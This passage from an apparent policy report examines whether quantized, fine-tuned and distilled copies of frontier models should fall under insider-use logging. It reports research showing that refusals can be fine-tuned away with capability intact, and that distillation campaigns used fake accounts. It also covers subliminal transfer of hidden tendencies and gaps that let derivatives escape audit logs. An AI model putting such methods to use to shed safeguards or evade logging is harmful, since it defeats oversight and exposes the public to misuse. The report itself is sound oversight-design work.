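A copy can also match the original's score while working differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 115 competition problems and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits, though the largest drop, from 13.9% to 10.7% for a 32-billion-weight model, was borderline. But the way a 7-billion-weight model solved problems changed. Across three runs, the original solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 with the help of test runs, while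 the quantized copy solved none without running code and 25 with test runs. These were older, weak models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer, stronger ones. A reviewer who knew the original's habits might still find a quantized copy's transcripts unfamiliar.

### Models that start out at four bits

Many open-weight models are no longer released as 16-bit files, which is what "the original" has meant so far. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes three large releases that store most of their weights in 4 bits: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and a 4-bit DeepSeek model. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts hold most of the weights and tolerate rounding well, so the developers quantized them and kept more sensitive parts at higher precision. *VR-SparseQuant*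 (2026) adds newer examples, including MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek use quantization-aware training, which exposes a model to rounding during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of the expert weights. At each step, the software rounds these weights to 4 bits, runs the model with the rounded values, uses the result to calculate a correction, and applies it to the master copy. After many steps, the master weights settle at values that still work well once rounded. When the model generates text during reinforcement learning, the developer runs the real 4-bit version.

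When a developer trains a model to run at 4 bits, the 4-bit version is the product, and the developer's test results apply to it. Moonshot AI reports all its benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking at 4 bits. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that rounding a model's weights after training often causes substantial losses when the model reasons at length, so the company used quantization-aware training to avoid them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was trained the same way from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards.

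A logging rule for "the original and any lower-precision copy" would not clearly cover these models' master weights. Those weights have a higher precision than the product and come before it, so a lawyer could argue that they are neither the original nor a lower-precision copy. They may never leave the training cluster, but an insider with access could run them. A rule covering the same model at any precision would avoid this argument.

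A copy can have a new digest without any loss of precision. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) converted Kimi K3's experts from one 4-bit format to another that suits its own chips, and quantized some of the other weights to 8 bits, without using any training data. It ran the converted model on eight chips. The model is still Kimi K3 for any practical purpose. On six tests, covering science questions, programming, long documents and agent tasks, it scored within 0.8 points of the original, sometimes slightly higher.

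### What fine-tuning adds to the weights

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning replaces a matrix W with W + ΔW, where the correction ΔW has as many numbers as W and training can set each one separately. LoRA, the adapter method, restricts the correction to the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W is an 8192 × 8192 matrix and the rank is 16, B is 8192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8192. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% of the 67 million in W. The rank limits how varied the correction can be, because every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B.

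If the same ratio held throughout a trillion-parameter model, the adapter would have about 4 billion numbers and take up 8 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for a full fine-tune at 16 bits. Anyone who has both the base and the adapter can compute W + BA once and save the result as an ordinary set of weights, which gives practically the same answers as the base with its adapter loaded. An auditor who judged a derivative's importance by its file size would therefore rate the same model very differently depending on how the staff saved it.

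A correction this small can transform a model's behaviour because most of the required knowledge and skill is already in W. The correction mainly has to change when and how the model uses them.

### Losing refusals without losing ability

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how much capability the model kept after fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took a near-final checkpoint that OpenAI had trained to refuse dangerous requests and trained it further to comply. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same.

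For logging, this is the most important result about fine-tuning. Refusals are largely separate from a model's abilities, so a developer's staff can remove them without rebuilding those abilities. Forethought's worry that insiders might fine-tune away a model's guardrails is therefore realistic, and the resulting model would lose little ability.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can make a small model comply with more harmful requests. The stated purpose of a fine-tune is therefore weak evidence about whether the new model still refuses them. A researcher who trained a model on careful medical advice would have to test whether it does.

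Fine-tuning doesn't always preserve ability. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) compares several ways of fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse the right requests, and all of them significantly lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers were promoting a rival technique that needs no fine-tuning, so they had a reason to look for this drop, but it is plausible because training on a narrow set of examples can overwrite other things the model has learned. Kim ran into a related problem when tuning the scales (the values of s) of 2-bit files. An early version tuned only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding general material raised this to 86.0%.

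These losses seem to come more from careless training than from a limit of fine-tuning itself. Wallace and colleagues kept the GPQA score up with only mild adjustments to their training settings, and Kim recovered part of the loss by broadening the data. Staff who want a capable copy will usually notice the decline and try again.

### When the copy is better than the original

Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in two domains. They assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure sum on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. At the round chip prices used earlier, a fine-tune that adds 1% to the training compute of a 2×10²⁶ FLOP model would cost about $2.8 million, which is similar in scale to that attacker's budget.

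In biology, the scores rose substantially. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one passed the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. But it stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, by one point on one of OpenAI's in-house biology tests and did worse on the others. The two scored about the same on a set of outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

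It is harder to say how much of this improvement was new skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of it to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a web browser, and some of it to greater ability in biology. Whatever the explanation, a copy that answers questions the original wouldn't, and looks things up more effectively, is more dangerous when an outsider uses it. The extra danger might be fairly small when the user is an insider who already has a helpful-only model with a browser.

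The results in cybersecurity were weaker. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where the model had to chain many steps, every version scored zero unless it had hints. The original never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general faults such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

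That finding is more than a year old. Later models, including Kimi K3, work through much longer tasks, and without those general faults, specialised training might add more. It might also add less if developers have already trained their models so heavily on this kind of work that little is left to gain.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either domain, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This conclusion supported OpenAI's decision to release the weights, so the company had an interest in it. OpenAI used its best training methods, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data and simple tools, and that they may have underestimated what the model could do, so their results are better read as a lower bound.

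### A presumption for copies

A logging rule can reasonably presume that a quantized or fine-tuned copy is as capable as its original. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, as with a crudely rounded 2-bit file, and the developer will then keep some unnecessary log entries. If a rule instead presumed that copies were weaker until tested, the first days of use would go unrecorded, and those might be the only days that matter for a copy that takes an afternoon to make. Thresholds determine how weak a copy has to be before its use can go unlogged.

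Fine-tuned copies need closer scrutiny than quantized ones. Quantization tends to leave a model's capability the same or slightly lower, whereas fine-tuning can raise it in a chosen domain. A copy could score two points lower than the original on a general test but twenty points higher in virology, and an auditor comparing overall averages would see only a slightly weaker model. The person who ordered the training knows which domain it was for, and the log should record it. The auditor then needs to test the copy in that domain as well, with prompts that the original would have refused.

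## How much capability does distillation carry over, and what does the log show of it?

A distilled student usually comes close to its teacher on the kinds of task its developer chose to teach, and lags further behind on others. The size of the gap depends heavily on how large the student is and what it already knew. A log of the teacher's usage will contain the queries that produced the student's training data, but not the queries people later send to the student.

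### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. In distillation, an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeats this over a very large amount of text.

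The algorithm tries to minimise a number called the loss. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the standard form. Leaving out a small term that keeps training stable, the loss for one token is equivalent to

L = (1 − λ) · [−log q(x)] + λ · τ² · KL(p_τ ‖ q_τ)

Here x is the token that really comes next in the training text, and q(x) is the probability the student gave it. The cross-entropy term, −log q(x), is large when the student gave the right token a low probability. The KL term measures how far the student's whole distribution, q, is from the teacher's, p. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

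KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions match, and about 0.23 in the Canberra example. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the text.

The temperature, τ, flattens both distributions before the comparison. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 90%, 8% and 2% become about 69%, 21% and 10%, so the student learns more about which wrong answers are nearly right. Multiplying by τ² makes up for the weaker corrections that flattened distributions produce. Busbridge and colleagues used only the teacher's distributions in their experiments (λ = 1) and didn't flatten them (τ = 1).

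Many developers train the student on text the teacher has written instead of on the teacher's probabilities. The loss is then −log q(a), where a is the token the teacher chose. In the example, the student would see "Canberra" nine times out of ten and "Sydney" about one time in twelve. Averaged over many samples, this loss equals KL(p ‖ q) plus a constant that the student can't change, so both methods push the student towards the same distribution. But one sampled word carries much less information than a full distribution, so training on text is noisier. If developers keep only the answers that pass a check, the student learns from answers that are better than the teacher's average, and may end up slightly better than the teacher.

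Outside customers usually have to distill from a model's text output. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't expose the probabilities that distillation in the strict sense requires. Staff who can run the weights can get those probabilities directly.

In on-policy distillation, which has become common inside laboratories, the student generates the text and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. The algorithm then reduces the divergence in the other direction, KL(q ‖ p). *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of a model distilled from seven in-house specialists, describes using only one number per token, the probability the specialist gave to the token the student had generated.

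To cover on-policy distillation, a logging rule would need to count scoring a text as use of the model. In this method the teacher takes text generated by the student as input and outputs only a list of numbers, so software that logs only generated text would have little or nothing to record.

### How close students come

DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly chains of reasoning from a checkpoint of its 671-billion-weight reasoning model R1, and fine-tuned six smaller open models on this text alone, without reinforcement learning. The student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1, and 62.1% on the GPQA science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on the same 32-billion-weight base model, which reached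 only 47% on AIME, so the examples from R1 gave the student skills that the base model hadn't learned through its own practice.

In newer work, students come even closer to matching their teachers, at least when both start from the same base model. Laboratories now often train several specialists from one base checkpoint, then distill them all into a fresh copy of that base. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They measured "recovery", the student's improvement over the base as a share of the best teacher's improvement. For the 8-billion-weight model, recovery was around 97% on the subjects the teachers specialised in. On AIME 2024, the base scored 27.1%, the best teacher 41.2%, and a student trained on the teachers' text 41.7%.

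In these experiments, Xie and colleagues found that training on filtered text gave nearly the same accuracy as training on full distributions or on-policy, although on-policy distillation took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as training on text. They also reran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy methods, and most of the advantage disappeared once they tuned the text-based training properly. The learning rate alone, which sets how big each adjustment to the weights is, could change a student's score by up to 11 points. A student's low score may therefore be due more to how it was trained than to the limits of distillation.

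A student that starts from the common base and learns from a specialist isn't made from the specialist's weights, so the two models are more like siblings than parent and child. A rule that listed the specialist and everything made from its weights would therefore miss the student. Listing the base instead would cover both.

### The student's own size

DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, learned from the same 800,000 examples as the 32-billion-weight one and scored only 28.9% on AIME. Busbridge and colleagues looked at this effect systematically. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on English web text, using up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for how well a student predicts text it hasn't seen. In simplified form it is

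L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's; lower is better. N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The value of g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with what the student could learn without one. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. A larger student, or one trained on more text, gets closer to its teacher. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

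Surprisingly, g grows as the teacher improves. Past some point it grows fast enough that a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The gap seems to affect reasoning as well as plain text prediction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites work in which small models struggled with the reasoning of much stronger ones, even when every step was correct. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty switching to the strongest teachers available. Logging only a developer's most capable model could therefore leave out the one its staff use as a teacher.

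Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data and computation, a model that learns directly from text does at least as well as a distilled one. Distillation is more efficient only up to a certain budget, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Both conditions will often hold at a frontier developer, where the teacher is already running and a smaller model is cheaper to serve. The formula is harder to apply there because it describes students that learn from a teacher throughout their first training run, while frontier developers do much of their distillation afterwards.

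### Unfamiliar subjects and long tasks

Average scores hide losses in some subjects. In Xie and colleagues' tests with the 8-billion-weight model, students that learned from text scored an average of 2 to 3 points below the base on subjects outside their teachers' specialities. On-policy students stayed within a point of the base. With larger teachers, students that learned from text still recovered most of the teachers' gains but lost more in other subjects, while on-policy students recovered a smaller share of the gains.

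A student's new skills can also be very specific. Students whose teachers specialised in mathematics, instruction following and database queries scored about 7 out of 100 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with about 61 for students with a WebShop specialist among their teachers.

By contrast, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes company experiments in which a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. The report gives no experimental design or numbers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter treatment of distillation. Still, its finding is compatible with that of Xie and colleagues. They used small models and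 narrow teachers, whereas a large student may already know plenty of biology and mainly lack the ability to reason about it. An auditor shouldn't assume that a student is harmless in a subject just because its training queries avoided that subject.

Long tasks are harder to teach. A student trained on a teacher's successful transcripts sees the situations the teacher got into, but not those its own mistakes will create. If a student makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps, it has a 22% chance of completing a 150-step task. A teacher that makes one on 0.2% of steps has a 74% chance. On-policy distillation addresses this problem by having the teacher score the student's own attempts.

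Transcripts also mix useful habits with mistakes and incidental details. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a program after a library update. The agent makes too broad a change, breaks something else, undoes the change, and then writes a smaller fix. A student model should learn to test widely and undo its mistakes, but it could just as easily copy the bad first attempt or the details of that one program. Luo and colleagues therefore treat a transcript as evidence of competence, not as the competence itself.

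On-policy distillation has its own problems with agents. *Muted Distillation* (2026) reports that a student with 4 billion weights came to reason for about twice as long per turn, even though its teacher was more concise. Given the student's unfinished reasoning, the teacher tended to continue it rather than conclude, so its scores rewarded length. Hiding the reasoning from the teacher removed that incentive. The student's unnecessary slowness is a nuisance for a company with many customers but matters little to an insider with one important job.

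Most published comparisons involve small models or short tasks, so it's unclear how much these weaknesses matter at the frontier.

### What the teacher's log holds

Suppose the developer in the earlier examples wants a cheaper model for programming. In March, an automated pipeline sends the logged model a million programming problems, and the answers average 10,000 tokens each. Lambert gives a million prompts as a typical size for this kind of dataset. If the logged model, which is the teacher here, has 500 billion weights, generating the answers takes about 10²² operations, or 1/20,000 of the number used to train it. That would cost about $14,000 at the chip prices used earlier, or perhaps several times more because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

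An auditor could see from the teacher model's log which account sent the problems, when it sent them, and what the model returned. The auditor could also estimate how much material a student model might have learned from.

In April, engineers start running the finished student model on a separate service that no rule requires anyone to log. In May, someone asks it to look for flaws in a government ministry's software. The auditor can infer from the March log entries that a student might exist and that it probably programs well, but those entries don't include the May request or the name of the person who made it.

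The student may also answer requests that the teacher would have refused. According to Anthropic, the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude don't carry over when another laboratory distills it. A developer could train the student on the teacher's refusals, since they are outputs too, but the teacher's answers to a million programming problems would include few of them.

Even a careful reader of the teacher's log could miss what the student learned. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program found that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls developed the same preference. This process, which they call subliminal learning, can also pass on harmful tendencies through data that looks benign. It happened only when teacher and student shared a base model, but in-house students often share one with their teachers.

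Knowledge can also pass between models without any training. In *D-Skill* (2026), a strong model's transcripts become written instructions that a weaker model reads before it starts work. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, a model with 35 billion weights went from 28.0 to 71.7 on a set of spreadsheet tasks, where the teacher scored 79.3. Across two agent benchmarks, the instructions closed 83% to 95% of the gap between the models. The instructions are a prompt, so they don't make the weaker model a derivative. They will appear in the log as part of the input only if the developer logs that model, and it may have decided that the model is too weak to be worth logging.

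### What Anthropic found in its traffic

Distillation by outsiders has been visible to the teacher model's developer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fake accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts and attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

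That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so most of the accounts could have looked ordinary on their own. The individual prompts also looked ordinary. In one that Anthropic gives as typical, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The pattern emerged only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

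In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The increase may come partly from new traffic and partly from accounts that Anthropic hadn't previously linked to Alibaba.

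The September report also shows a limit of traffic analysis. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from services through which other people used Claude. The exchanges in Anthropic's records would have come from those people, and most were presumably ordinary work. Anyone with a copy of a teacher model's saved answers can train on them without querying the teacher again. A usage log that keeps full inputs and outputs also contains such answers, so its custodians need to guard it almost as carefully as the model's weights.

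Several people have questioned how much the campaigns mattered. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges minor and probably the work of a small team, though he thought the hundreds of billions of tokens that MiniMax and Moonshot might have collected could meaningfully improve a model. He thinks distillation helps most in early fine-tuning and when a developer enters a new field, and that it contributes a shrinking share of the final result as reinforcement learning grows. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that frontier outputs are an efficient way to start training a reasoning model but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Much of the scepticism that Lichtenberg (2026) collected for Fortune, in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, was about Anthropic's own use of other people's data, which doesn't affect whether its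 counts are right.

The US government takes the opposite view to Lambert's. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. It also reports that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Lambert considers unlikely given the release dates. China's commerce ministry said the US accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

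For logging, the size of the benefit matters less than whether Anthropic identified the traffic correctly. Its February account is reasonable evidence that a provider can spot large-scale distillation by outsiders. The clues Anthropic describes are specific, and it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. However, it hasn't published the underlying records, and it used the episode to argue for export controls that would hurt its competitors.

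### Why insiders are different

Anthropic's detection of distillation by outsiders is much weaker evidence that a developer could spot distillation by its own staff. Anthropic's best clues came from people's attempts to hide who they were, but an employee with a real account doesn't need a false identity or a proxy service. An internal log should be better than Anthropic's customer records at showing who sent each query, but it lacks a way to tell a suspicious distillation job from the many legitimate ones.

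Laboratories routinely distill their own models, according to Anthropic's February account, which gives the example of smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate experts in mathematics, programming, agent work and following instructions, then distilling them into one model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that there were more than ten of these teacher models, and lists other developers that do much the same. Lambert adds that frontier laboratories keep some models only for internal use, to generate synthetic training data. The log for such a model would consist mostly of repetitive, high-volume requests on narrow subjects, the same pattern that exposed the outsiders.

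The volume of logged use would help reveal distillation in one case, when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout its first training run. The teacher then has to process every token the student sees, which can run to trillions. For a large student with a large budget, Busbridge and colleagues' formula suggests spending about as much computation on running the teacher as on training the student. A job that size would stand out in any developer's accounts. By contrast, DeepSeek's students needed fewer than a million fine-tuning examples, and even a million would not stand out.

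A clause like the one New York removed, which covered student models with "similar capabilities", would make the developer responsible for recognising those models. But the auditor still couldn't identify them from the teacher's log, because the same million entries could be training data for a customer product or a private model, or test questions for next month's evaluation. To tell these apart, the auditor would need to know what the developer trained afterwards, and those records are on the training cluster.

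## When is a derivative capable enough to be logged?

A developer should log a derivative if it gives insiders an ability that people outside the company can't get. Nobody can measure this when the copy is made, so the most workable rule is to log every known derivative of a logged model from the start and stop only once an outside tester has shown that the derivative is weak. Rules based on added computation alone, descent alone or test scores alone are simpler, but each fails in cases that will come up often.

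### Added computation

The best-argued figure for computation comes from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but didn't say whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tuned it past. Counting every fine-tune seemed impractical, because most take less than 1% of the computation of the original training, and Hugging Face alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model, and proposed counting fine-tuning only above that amount.

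Their calculation uses a scaling law from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how a model's performance depends on its training. The law relates the computation C to the prediction loss L:

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

Going by the study's data, Pistillo and Villalobos take the random variation in loss to be about 1%. They therefore want to see a fall of 2% before they are 95% confident that a model has really improved. To bring the loss down to 0.98 of its old value, computation has to rise by a factor of

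0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. It counts whether the developer does the extra training in one run or several.

Under Chinchilla's own formula, a 2% fall in loss would take much more than 15% extra computation, because some of the loss remains however long training lasts and the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the rest. Other kinds of training can improve a model with much less computation. In a footnote, Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved a model's performance on various tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original training computation.

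A more exact figure than 15% still wouldn't work as a minimum for logging, because the test detects new capability and a copy can be dangerous without any. In the running example, an extra 15% of training compute would cost about $42 million at the chip prices used earlier. The 1% fine-tune is far below that, and the 4-bit copy adds almost nothing. Yet both will usually keep most of the original's ability, and the fine-tune may also have lost its refusals. This isn't a flaw in the proposal, which was about models growing past a legal threshold.

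Added computation is more useful for detecting when a model has become more capable than its parent. In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's weights into part of a larger network and then trains the result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation needed to train the larger model from scratch. The larger model might be capable enough to log even if its parent was not, and a 15% increase in total computation would be a reasonable point to test it.

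### Descent from a logged model

A rule based on descent easily covers the 4-bit copy and the fine-tune, since both come from the original's weights. Distilled models are harder to cover, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two options for lawmakers. The law could cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little computation the student took. Or it could set the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, because distillation can cut the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten.

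The student in the running example took 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would be covered if coverage followed the teacher, but it would fall below a lowered American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The tenfold reduction in compute is also weakly supported. It rests partly on how much smaller some students were than their teachers, which doesn't measure how much less compute they needed to match their teachers' performance. Pistillo and Villalobos's plotted comparison of language models at equal performance shows a 60% reduction in compute, or a factor of 2.5. Related techniques in reinforcement learning did reduce compute around tenfold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments behind their estimates had other purposes.

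Their rule that coverage follows the teacher applies even if the company never releases the teacher, which they call an "incognito" model. A company could train a model above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only a student that falls below it. They warn that catching this depends on regulators verifying the computation that companies report and checking for models that nobody outside the company can use. For a rule about insiders, the unreleased teacher is the most important model on the list, so its students should be on the list too, at least at first.

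Logging every derivative of a frontier model would also cover many models with narrow abilities. Suppose a support team uses the original model to sort 50,000 customer emails into 12 categories, then trains a small model on the answers to do the sorting more cheaply. The small model can't do anything else, but it is still a derivative of the company's most capable model, as is any model later trained on its answers. Pistillo and Villalobos thought their proposals would be easy to enforce because fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, but any one of those organisations could have hundreds of models like the email sorter.

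Logging every derivative would annoy staff and fill the log with material that no reviewer wants to read. It might also discredit the rule. People who have to log their use of an email sorter will look for exceptions, and a badly drafted exception could exempt the capable models the rule is meant to cover.

### The EU's test for similar models

Measuring capability directly would distinguish the email sorter from the 4-bit copy. The EU's Code of Practice already has a procedure for treating a model more leniently based on how it compares with another. The procedure is in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted for developers of the most advanced models.

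The developer starts by choosing a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed a full risk assessment that was reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, a company is assumed to know its own models well.

Another model then counts as "similarly safe or safer", with regard to a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

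- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of both general ability and the abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

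The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. A model that passes is exempt from some duties, including independent external testing.

Unchanged, this test would exempt the wrong models from logging. The original model could be the reference, and a 4-bit copy would pass because it normally scores no higher than the original. A fine-tune without refusals should fail because its safeguards are different. Passing the 4-bit copy makes sense under the Code, which is meant to identify whether a new model adds risk beyond that of a model the developer has already assessed. But logging should still cover the copy, because it is just as capable as the original.

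The fix is to compare the derivative with models that outsiders already have. If it does no better than those, an insider gains little by using it in secret. The Code also has a precedent for this comparison, since its security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights, presumably because protecting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model.

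### How much of the lead a derivative keeps

The case for comparing a derivative with public models is that the threat from an insider depends partly on what models others have. Forethought considers exclusive access most dangerous when one project is far ahead of its competitors, and one of its proposed remedies is for developers to share capabilities with several independent groups. If rival companies and government security teams have a model as good as the insider's, they have some chance of noticing or countering what the insider does with it.

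What matters, then, is how much of the original's lead over public models the derivative keeps. For any one domain, such as hacking or biology, this is

retention = (derivative − best public model) / (original − best public model)

Suppose the original scores 80 on a test of hacking, the best public model scores 50 and the derivative scores 71. Retention is the share of the original's lead over the public model that the derivative keeps, which here is (71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.70. At 1 the derivative would have kept the whole lead, and at 0 or below it would offer insiders nothing that outsiders lack. Dividing the derivative's score by the original's gives 89%, but this overstates the derivative's advantage because the public model already reaches 63% of the original's score.

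Each domain needs its own calculation. The next table, also invented for illustration, describes a student model distilled mainly to find software flaws.

| Domain | Original | Best public model | Student | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 80 | 50 | 71 | 0.70 |
| Biology | 76 | 60 | 48 | −0.75 |
| Persuasion | 70 | 62 | 46 | −2.00 |
| Long-term planning | 74 | 56 | 47 | −0.50 |
| Average score | 75 | 57 | 53 | −0.22 |

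The student is weaker on average than the public model, so a rule based on the average would exempt it. But it would still be the second-best model in the table at hacking, by a wide margin, and its ability in biology doesn't matter to someone planning to break into a ministry's network.

Retention is unreliable when the original's lead is small. If the original scores 52 and the public model 50, a one-point error in the derivative's score changes retention by 0.5. If the original has no lead, retention can't be calculated, even though a developer could still fine-tune a copy into an exceptional hacker. So retention describes a derivative well, but the numerator alone, the derivative's score minus the public model's, is a better basis for deciding on an exemption. It also doesn't require the original's score, which may be known only to the developer if the model is unreleased.

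Even a domain as narrow as cyber-defence may need to be divided further. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) applies new scoring methods to a multi-stage benchmark of this work. On the first stage, the median open-weight model led the median closed one by 0.63 to 0.43 under the old scoring, but trailed it by 0.63 to 0.70 under the new. Different models led different stages, so the researchers did not combine the results into one score. A logging rule would have to specify the tests and scoring in advance, or the developer could choose those that made its derivative look weakest.

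### Which public model?

"Public" could mean the best model that anyone can pay to use or the best one that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A derivative that scored 350 would be weaker than the best model on sale but stronger than any model the public could download.

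Downloadable models are a safer baseline for exemptions than models that companies only sell access to. Companies usually train the models they sell to refuse dangerous requests, so an outsider can't get from them what an insider gets from a helpful-only copy with the same scores. Outsiders who have a model's weights can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss-120b. A company can also withdraw a model from sale after it has been used to justify an exemption, which would lower the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that releasing weights is irreversible, even if hosting websites later remove the files, so a baseline of downloadable models won't fall in this way.

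It does mean logging more derivatives for longer. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the closed ones on sale depend on the method and the subject:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Many benchmarks, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
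| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

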